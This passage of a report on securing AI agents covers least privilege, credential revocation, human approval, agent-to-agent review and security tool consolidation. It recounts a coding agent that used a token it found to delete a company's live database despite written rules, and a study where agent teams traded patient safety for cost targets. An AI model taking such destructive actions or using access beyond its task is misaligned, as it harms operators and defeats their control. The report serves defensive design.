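The paper contains no measurements of delay, blocked attacks or prevented incidents, and the system runs only in a few private pilots. The abstract describes four of the five functions as built and running, but the status table lists discovery as "partial" because nothing yet runs the code that searches for agents.

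Oswal and Cadeddu also disclose that a component meant to verify records verified nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. A company with a similar system should regularly test it with a request that it ought to refuse.

### Reducing what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent might be allowed to use one mailbox and change bank details, but not to approve payments. Narrow token scopes are one way to enforce this. Least privilege can't remove a permission that the job needs. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked.

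Just-in-time credentials, which the agencies recommend for high-impact actions, give an agent a permission only when it needs it. The invoice agent would normally have no right to change bank details, and would receive a five-minute token for one change after the manager approved it. With six changes a day, the permission would exist for at most 30 minutes. A thief who copied the agent's credentials at night would probably be unable to change any bank details with them.

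Isolation, or sandboxing, confines the agent to an environment that contains only the files and connections it needs, so a hijacked agent can't read or use passwords kept outside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Rate and spending limits reduce the damage from an attack even if nobody recognises it. The thief whom Read and McCarthy traced made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's model service in 30 hours, an average of about 7.4 a second. A limit of one call a second would have allowed at most 108,000 in that time. A daily spending limit would work the same way for an agent that makes payments. Either limit has to be high enough for busy days, and an attacker can use the spare capacity.

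Reversible operations give people time to correct a mistake. When a supplier's bank account is changed, the finance system could keep paying the old account for 48 hours while someone checks with the supplier. A storage service could hide deleted data for two days before erasing it. Nobody can reliably recall a sent email, but the company can hold outgoing messages in an outbox for a few minutes.

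### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. PocketOS founder Jer Crane, quoted in Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), said the agent chose "entirely on its own initiative" to resolve an issue by deleting the database.

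Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, explains how the agent deleted it. The agent found a long-lived Railway API token on the user's machine, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

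The agent used the token to send Railway's API one command, which deleted the storage volume that held the live database. The API carried out the deletion immediately, whereas someone deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane said that the deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

Crane reported that the backups were gone too. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion extended to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway eventually recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

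Afterwards the agent wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the safety rules it had violated. If the list was accurate, the agent acted as it did despite written instructions not to.

People could make the same mistake. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had meant to delete one of two volumes but used the same API command on the other, according to their support thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee confirmed that the command deleted data immediately and permanently.

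Several controls might have helped PocketOS:

| Control | Effect on the PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|
| Detection followed by revocation | Too slow for a nine-second deletion |
| A separate identity for the agent | None, because the agent used a token it had found |
| A gateway for the agent's tools | None, unless the machine could reach Railway only through the gateway |
| An approval prompt in the coding tool | Uncertain, because the command identified the volume only by a long code |
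| A token limited to the staging environment | Would have blocked the deletion |
| Isolation from the file containing the token | Would have blocked the deletion, unless the agent found another token |
| A 48-hour delay in Railway's API | Would have let the deletion start but made it easy to undo |

Railway chose to delay volume deletions, a change it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). This was a good choice because the delay applies to any token and any caller, including a customer who picks the wrong volume. It wouldn't help if an agent leaked the data or overwrote individual records.

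Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that these tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong, because the invoice agent also has a fixed set of tools and could still redirect a supplier's payments.

### How long it takes to stop an agent

When prevention fails, someone has to revoke the agent's access, meaning withdraw its credential or permission early. The exposure window is the time during which the agent can continue to do harm:

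exposure window = detection time + decision time + remaining token life

The last term exists because many access tokens are self-contained. The receiving system checks the token's signature and expiry time itself, without contacting the identity provider to confirm that the token is still valid. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) examines this problem in Microsoft's identity provider. Disabling an account and revoking its sessions stops it from getting new tokens, but an existing token may work for up to 90 more minutes.

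Shared revocation signals shorten this delay. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a standard "session revoked" message for "human or robotic users". The identity provider sends it to the applications, which can then refuse a token before it expires.

ERNW, a security firm, tested Microsoft's version of the system. SharePoint and Teams mostly refused revoked tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. These figures are rough because ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* allows for delays of up to 15 minutes.

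The next table combines these results with invented detection and decision times. It assumes either that a token has its full 90 minutes left or that a signal needs one minute to take effect.

| Response | Detection | Decision | Token still works | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person searches delayed logs, no shared signal | 90 min | 30 min | 90 min | 210 min |
| A person searches delayed logs, shared signal | 90 min | 30 min | 1 min | 121 min |
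| An automatic rule, no shared signal | 1 min | 0 min | 90 min | 91 min |
| An automatic rule, shared signal | 1 min | 0 min | 1 min | 2 min |

The signal saves 89 minutes in both cases, but this is 42% of the window when a person searches the logs and 98% when a rule responds automatically. A company that takes hours to notice an attack would gain more from faster detection.

Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect supported shared signals. Even for those services, the program requesting a token specifies whether it should be revocable, so a thief with a stolen refresh token may be able to request one that isn't. Some revocable tokens last up to 28 hours, so access can continue for longer than with an ordinary token if no event triggers the signal.

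Other companies' applications can't join Microsoft's system directly, but they can use the open standard, which the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved in September 2025. A companion document meant to help different products work together was still being revised a year later, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

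Even a 210-minute window may be short enough to correct a wrong account number, which does no harm until the next payment, but two minutes would have been too long to prevent the PocketOS deletion. Fast, irreversible actions therefore need a check before they run, unless the company can make them reversible. Railway's new delay does this by extending the time to correct a mistake from seconds to two days.

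### Human approval

The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions and want system designers or operators to decide which actions need it, rather than the agent.

People pay less attention to approval requests as the number of requests grows, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's test with paid participants is stronger evidence of fatigue. Hyrax reports that the participants blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they look more carefully at a whole plan than at single commands.

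Other studies support this, though some are small. In a check before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

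Users may not block more overreach by writing rules in advance than by judging each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who judged actions one at a time approved 40% of the overreaching actions they were shown. In the initial sample of 94 people, participants who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the difference could be from about 10 to 40 points.

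A company can reduce fatigue by asking for approval less often. If the invoice agent handles 200 invoices a day with four tool calls each, approving every call would mean 800 prompts a day, but approving only changes to bank details might mean six. A manager who spent five minutes on each could check them in half an hour.

The prompt should also explain what the action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes organising the evidence around the cumulative consequences of an agent's steps. For the invoice agent, the prompt could state that all future payments to supplier 4471 would go to an account number taken from an outside email. The manager would still need information that the attacker can't control, and could get it by calling the supplier on the number in the contract.

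### Agents that check other agents

Agents can also review one another's work, which would save people time. The agencies recommend using redundant agents to validate each other's outputs and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that review by other agents is unreliable. The researchers compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose the goals so that no program could meet both, and the results therefore showed which one the agents favoured.

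With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 to 36 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

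Assigning each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, or having the manager review everything did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped with some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file.

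Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, and less likely to fix any harm they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

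The study used only Claude models and measured how agents balance competing goals, not whether they catch errors or attacks, so it doesn't refute the agencies' advice. But it suggests that a reviewing agent needs a clear responsibility and the power to act on it. For example, a company could make one agent responsible for preventing payments to accounts the supplier hasn't confirmed, and let it block them.

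If the reviewer runs on the same model as the invoice agent, the same hidden text might mislead both. The rule that holds a change of bank details until a manager approves it doesn't depend on either agent's judgement, so the company should keep it even if the reviewer performs well.

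## Merging security tools compared with other remedies

A single rule in one product can hold a change of bank details until a manager approves it. Many other controls need several products to work together. A detector may need both the mail log and the finance log, and revoking an agent's access has to take effect in every application the agent uses. A company can connect the products it already owns or consolidate them, which means replacing them with one vendor's platform.

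According to ITWeb's *Countering cyber tool sprawl with security platforms* (2026), the research firm Forrester defines a security platform as several controls from one vendor that share a user interface and a data model. The shared data model is the part that reduces fragmentation.

### The case for consolidation

The main argument for consolidation is that it speeds up the response to attacks. In Computer Weekly's *Security platform consolidation in 2026* (2025), John Bruce argues that the real harm of having too many tools is slow response. An attacker can cross a network in minutes, while analysts are still switching between tools and combining data by hand. Bruce is the security chief of Quorum Cyber, which sells managed security services.

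Much of the evidence comes from a survey by IBM and Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor. IBM (2025) and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,000 executives in 21 industries and 18 countries between July and September 2024. Their organisations had an average of 83 security products from 29 vendors. Organisations that had consolidated their tools took an average of 72 fewer days to detect an incident and 84 fewer days to contain one.

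The full study, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend*, measured consolidation by asking executives four scaled questions about their organisation: how large a role consolidation plays in its security strategy, how consolidated its tools are, how well and how regularly it removes outdated products, and how far it has adopted platforms. The researchers averaged the four scores to give each organisation a "platformization index", then looked for links between the index and results, in places by dividing the organisations into quarters. Organisations that had adopted platforms reported an average return on investment of 101%, compared with 28% for those that had not. Among adopters, 80% had full visibility into vulnerabilities and threats, compared with 28% of non-adopters.

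The IBM Institute for Business Value's March 2026 follow-up, *Elusive threats, elastic defense*, used a new survey of 1,000 executives, 400 of them in general roles such as chief executive or finance chief. Their organisations averaged 73 security products from 22 vendors and about $17 billion in annual revenue. The two samples differ, so the fall in the average from 83 products to 73 doesn't show that any company cut tools.

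The follow-up also describes one customer, TELUS Digital, which chose a platform and now responds to incidents 65% faster. TELUS Digital credits automated investigation and response, but it might have achieved some of the improvement by automating its older tools.

BCG, a consulting firm, surveyed about 300 security leaders in 2026 and found that most had consolidated their vendors in 18 of 24 product categories. Only 23% had applied monitoring or logging to agents, and fewer than 20% had adopted governance of non-human identities. BCG did not measure whether consolidation improved security, but its figures suggest that a company can merge many of its security tools and still not monitor its agents.

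The claim that too many tools weaken security is older than today's agents. The Ponemon Institute surveyed more than 3,400 security and IT professionals for IBM's *Security Response Planning on the Rise, But Containing Attacks Remains an Issue* (2020). Respondents estimated that each incident required coordination across about 19 tools.

Organisations with more than 50 tools rated their own ability to detect attacks at 5.83 out of ten, compared with 6.66 for organisations with fewer tools. This 0.83-point difference, reported as "8% lower", is about 8% of the ten-point scale and about 12% of the higher score. Nobody tested how many attacks either group detected.

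The same survey found a larger difference in a more concrete measure, the rate of significantly disruptive incidents. Of the organisations that applied a response plan across the whole business, 39% had suffered such an incident in the previous two years, compared with 62% of the others. This is also only a correlation, but a response plan costs much less than a new platform.

### How well the surveys support the case

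IBM and Palo Alto Networks sell platforms and installation services, and their 2025 study ends with an invitation to contact them. Their commercial interest is a reason to check whether the study rules out other explanations for the 72 days, though it doesn't make the findings false.

Self-reporting is one such explanation, because the same executives scored their organisation's progress towards a platform and reported its results. Someone who persuaded the board to buy a platform has a reason to remember the results favourably. The gap in attitudes is suspiciously wide, with 96% of adopters calling security a source of value, compared with 8% of non-adopters. The IBM Institute for Business Value also reports that the index explains 48% of the variation in return on investment, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. Some executives may be generally optimistic and rate both progress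 and returns highly, which could produce part of that correlation.

Company size could also explain part of the difference. Large companies tend to own more products and have more machines and accounts to search. The 2025 study doesn't mention adjusting for size. Suppose small companies take 100 days to detect an incident and large ones take 200, whether or not they have a platform. If 86% of platform users are small and 86% of the other companies are large, the averages are 114 and 186 days, a gap of 72 days even though the platform has no effect. Such an extreme split is unlikely, so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

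Good management might also explain both consolidation and faster detection, since a well-run security department detects incidents quickly and has the time and budget to consolidate. BCG found that more mature organisations tend to consolidate to reduce complexity, while less mature ones do it mainly to save money. The IBM index also partly measures good management, because one of its four questions is about how well an organisation removes outdated products, which a good department would do with or without a platform.

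The 2026 follow-up combined the times to identify, contain and recover from incidents into a resilience score, then modelled how six factors, including technology fragmentation, influenced that score. It examined the strongest factors more closely and named several specific contributors to resilience, such as the use of generative AI and the maturity of AI data governance. It didn't name fragmentation among them or repeat the 72-day and 84-day differences. These omissions don't prove that fragmentation is harmless, but they leave the report's recommendation of a platform weakly supported.

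A more convincing study would follow the same companies before and after they consolidated, compare them with similar companies that waited, and take detection times from incident records. Until someone does this, the surveys are reasonable evidence that organisations with platforms report better results, but not that a typical company would gain 72 days by buying one.

### The CrowdStrike outage

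The first argument against consolidation is the risk of common-mode failure, in which a single fault makes many systems fail at once. The defective update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to its endpoint tool, Falcon, on 19 July 2024 showed how far such a fault can spread.

Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of one type of file listed 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never needed to read it. The new file required a specific value there, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated check had passed the file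 because it was also written for 21 values.

The update reached Falcon users around the world at once. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, which is under 1% of Windows devices according to Doan and Day (2024) in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*. Although CrowdStrike had only about 15% of its market, the outage hit every Fortune 500 airline and roughly 75% of the top healthcare organisations and banks, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix, which sells insurance and monitoring for such outages, estimated in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

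The evidence for hospitals is better. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34%, based on internet scans that were already running and could show when hospital systems stopped responding. The researchers classified 239 of the 1,098 affected services as patient-facing, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring fetuses. The internet scans can't prove that the update caused every disruption, but the timing makes it the likely cause of most. Recovery was slow in some places because someone had to work on each machine directly.

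The outage is weaker evidence against consolidation than it appears. A company with 83 products from 29 vendors would still have lost its Windows machines if one of the 83 was Falcon. Installing a second endpoint tool on the same machines would not have helped, and it would have added another program that could crash them. Running different operating systems on different machines did limit the damage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux and macOS machines, which don't use the defective type of file, kept working.

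Consolidation would make such a fault more damaging if the same supplier also provided the company's sign-in service, log storage and tools for restoring machines. A company that lost all of these at once would struggle to find out what had happened or to start repairs.

Staged updates reduce this risk whether or not a company merges its security tools. CrowdStrike now sends new files to a small group of machines before wider groups, and lets customers choose where and when to install them. A company could update its test machines first and its payment servers last, but the machines updated last would get protection against new attacks later.

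### Missing logs at Microsoft

Security products can also fail in ways that are harder to notice than a crash. In September 2024, a fault at Microsoft left customers with security products that were still running but had incomplete data. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that the trouble began on 2 September, after a fix for Microsoft's log collection service triggered a bug in an internal monitoring program, which then failed to upload some of the logs. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround. It couldn't recover some of the data.

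The missing records included sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity provider. These logs feed Sentinel (Microsoft's SIEM), Purview and Defender for Cloud. A customer that used all three to check one another could have had the same gap in each. Microsoft confirmed that it ended the fault by rolling back a service change, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

A second product is useful as a check only if it has a separate source of data, which switching vendors doesn't guarantee. Another vendor's SIEM might have relied on the same Entra logs and left the same gap. The invoice agent's finance system, however, would have kept its own record of the change of bank details.

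### Two weaker tools or one stronger tool

A simple calculation shows when a second tool is worth having. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company can run two separate detectors that each miss 20% of harmful actions, or a platform that misses only 10% because it has better-joined data. If the two detectors' misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful actions. If they tend to miss the same actions, the figure is higher:

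probability that both miss = 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r

Here r is the correlation between the two tools' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both tools always miss the same actions. The pair misses a smaller share of actions than the platform if 0.04 + 0.16r is less than 0.10, so r must be below 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375.

| Correlation (r) | Missed by both tools | Compared with the platform's 10% |
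|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | Better |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | Better |
| 0.375 | 10% | Equal |
| 0.5 | 12% | Worse |
| 1 | 20% | Worse |

Shared data can easily push r above the limit. Suppose 10% of harmful actions never reach a log that both tools use, and each tool independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but together they miss 11.1%, which corresponds to an r of 0.44. The pair is now slightly worse than the platform. (The platform would need another source of data too, or it would also miss the unlogged 10%.)

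The calculation also assumes that someone reads the alerts from both tools. If staff read all of the first tool's alerts but only half of the second's, the pair misses 12% even if the tools' errors are independent. The pair misses less than the platform only if staff read more than 62.5% of the second tool's alerts. Two tools also produce up to twice as many false alarms, which makes staff more likely to ignore alerts.

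A company can estimate r by staging the same attacks against both tools. If each tool misses 20 of 100 attacks and 10 of those are the same, r is 0.375. A hundred attacks give only a rough estimate, but even a smaller test could show that the second tool catches almost nothing the first one misses.

This comparison applies only to tools that monitor the same actions. Many products in a fragmented stack monitor different things, such as laptops and mailboxes, so one can't take over when another fails, and a company with 83 products can still have very little redundancy.

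### Dependence, migration and reach

A company that buys most of its security from one supplier has less bargaining power at renewal. BCG reports that established vendors are already asking customers to pay more for AI features. Bruce supports consolidation but recommends open standards, clear exit strategies and keeping some specialist tools. One practical test is whether the company can export its logs and detection rules in a form that another product can use.

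Moving to a platform can also create new gaps. Staff have to reconnect each log source and rewrite each detection rule, and a rule that breaks may simply stop raising alerts. If a company moved 200 rules and 95% of them worked, it would have ten broken rules and might not notice. It can find them by testing every rule with a harmless event before switching off the old product. Running both products during the move is safer but means paying for both.

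The IBM Institute for Business Value recommends that platforms be modular, so that customers can adopt them in parts, and at least as secure as the products they replace. It also warns that vendors often build a single user interface over products that still operate independently. A company that bought such a platform would pay for the migration but keep most of the fragmentation.

The platform may also be unable to reach the agent. If the invoice agent runs on its vendor's servers and the finance system comes from another supplier, the platform receives only the records those two companies provide. Of the five gaps (coverage, attribution, correlation, meaning and time), consolidation mainly helps with correlation and may shorten delays. It won't show that the agent was using the clerk's login or that a fraudster wrote the email.

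### Comparing the remedies

A company has five other remedies, and it can combine any of them with a platform. No study has tested them against one another, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Remedy | Main cost | Time to first benefit | What it improves most | Effect on a fraudulent change of bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Licences, migration and retraining | Months or years | Correlation within the platform | May help staff find it afterwards |
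| Shared data layer over existing tools | Storage and a connector for each source | Weeks | Correlation across suppliers | Lets staff trace it to the email |
| One policy service | Changes to each agent's connections, and a delay for every action | Weeks for one agent | Control before an action | Can hold it for approval |
| Identity repair | Staff time and new accounts | Days for one agent | Attribution | Shows which agent made it |
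| Fewer permissions | Staff time and some broken tasks | Hours or days | Limits on possible damage | Blocks it if the agent loses the right to make it |
| Fewer agents | Lost automation | Hours or days | Number of agents to control | Prevents it if a person takes over the task |

A shared data layer copies records from existing products into one store with common field names. It can provide much of the speed that supporters of consolidation want without replacing those products. Forrester analyst Allie Mellen told a security conference in June 2026 that platforms aren't necessarily a cure for tool sprawl and that solid data foundations are best, according to ITWeb. IBM's 2020 survey supports this remedy as well as consolidation, since 63% of high-performing organisations said interoperable tools had improved their response to attacks.

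The data layer also reduces the number of connections. Linking every pair of 83 products would take 83 × 82 / 2 = 3,403 connectors, while linking each product to one store takes 83. Few companies would need every connector in either design, and they could start with the logs for their riskiest agents. For the invoice agent, these are the mail log, the finance log and the record kept by the agent's own software. The company still has to maintain the connectors when suppliers change their products, and a failure in the shared store can affect every tool that relies on it.

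A single policy service does more to prevent harm because it can hold a request before it takes effect. It is also harder to introduce because staff have to reroute each agent's requests through it and define which actions to allow. A company could start with the few actions that are expensive or impossible to undo.

Identity repair means giving agents their own accounts and short-lived credentials. The 2026 study by the IBM Institute for Business Value found that organisations with high AI identity risk had a 52% higher rate of security incidents, even after adjusting for size. This is better evidence than the study offers for consolidation, but the risk score includes how urgently an organisation needs to close its identity gaps, and a recent incident may make executives feel more urgency. BCG found that organisations with more AI-specific controls, including agent logging and identity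 governance, were far less likely to report significant harm from several AI-related problems. This is also a correlation, and well-run organisations may have more safeguards of every kind.

Giving each program its own account early also makes the other remedies more useful, because neither a data layer nor a platform can distinguish between programs that share an account. The company can keep the new accounts if it later changes platform.

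Removing permissions is often the cheapest remedy, and it works even if nobody detects an attack. For example, an attacker can't trick an agent into changing bank details if the agent doesn't have permission to change them. But it can be hard to find out which permissions an agent needs. Staff can check which ones it has used in the past three months, but they might remove one that it needs only at the end of the year.

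A company can also run fewer agents, which is the remedy vendors have least reason to recommend. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating them. If nobody reads a weekly report, the company can cancel it and retire the agent that writes it. A clerk could also take over the invoice agent's few daily changes to bank details. This may cost less than building reliable controls for that agent, though not if it handled thousands of changes.

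Consolidation makes more sense when products do the same job and their contracts are about to expire, since the company has to spend money on them anyway. A company with three endpoint tools could reasonably keep only one. It would have less reason to replace a working finance log or a specialist agent monitor just to have fewer suppliers.

### One decision point and several monitors

The six agencies recommend a central policy decision point to rule on each request, and several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. They don't explain how these fit together, but centralising decisions doesn't conflict with spreading out monitoring, because the two are different tasks.

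Decisions need to be consistent. If a company has three policy services with different rules, an agent that one of them refuses may find a route through another. Suppose each service wrongly allows 5% of harmful requests, the errors are independent and the agent can try all three. At least one service would then allow

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of the harmful requests. Requiring all three to agree would solve this problem but create another. If each wrongly refused 5% of legitimate requests, the company would block about 14% of its agents' proper work. With one service, staff have one set of rules to correct.

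Monitoring works better with separate records, because a mismatch between the agent's record and the finance system's shows staff where to look. If three independent monitors each missed 5% of harmful actions, only one in 8,000 (0.05³) would get past all three. This benefit disappears if all three read the policy service's log, because none of them could detect an action that bypassed the service.

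For the invoice agent, one monitor could compare the manager's approvals with the finance system's change log, and another could compare the agent's own record with the mail log. The people who manage the policy service should not be able to edit either monitor's records. An attacker who took over the policy service could then approve a fraudulent change but would still leave evidence outside that service.

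The company can centralize control and still run several copies of the policy service with the same rules, so that one hardware failure doesn't stop every agent. A bad rule sent to all the copies at once would still make them all fail together, as happened with the Falcon update. The company should try a new rule on a few agents first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

A platform can fit this arrangement if at least one monitor stays outside it. The company might buy its policy service, endpoint tool and SIEM from one supplier, but send a copy of the finance log to storage that the supplier can't change. This would cost far less than duplicating every product and would protect the record of the invoice agent's riskiest action.
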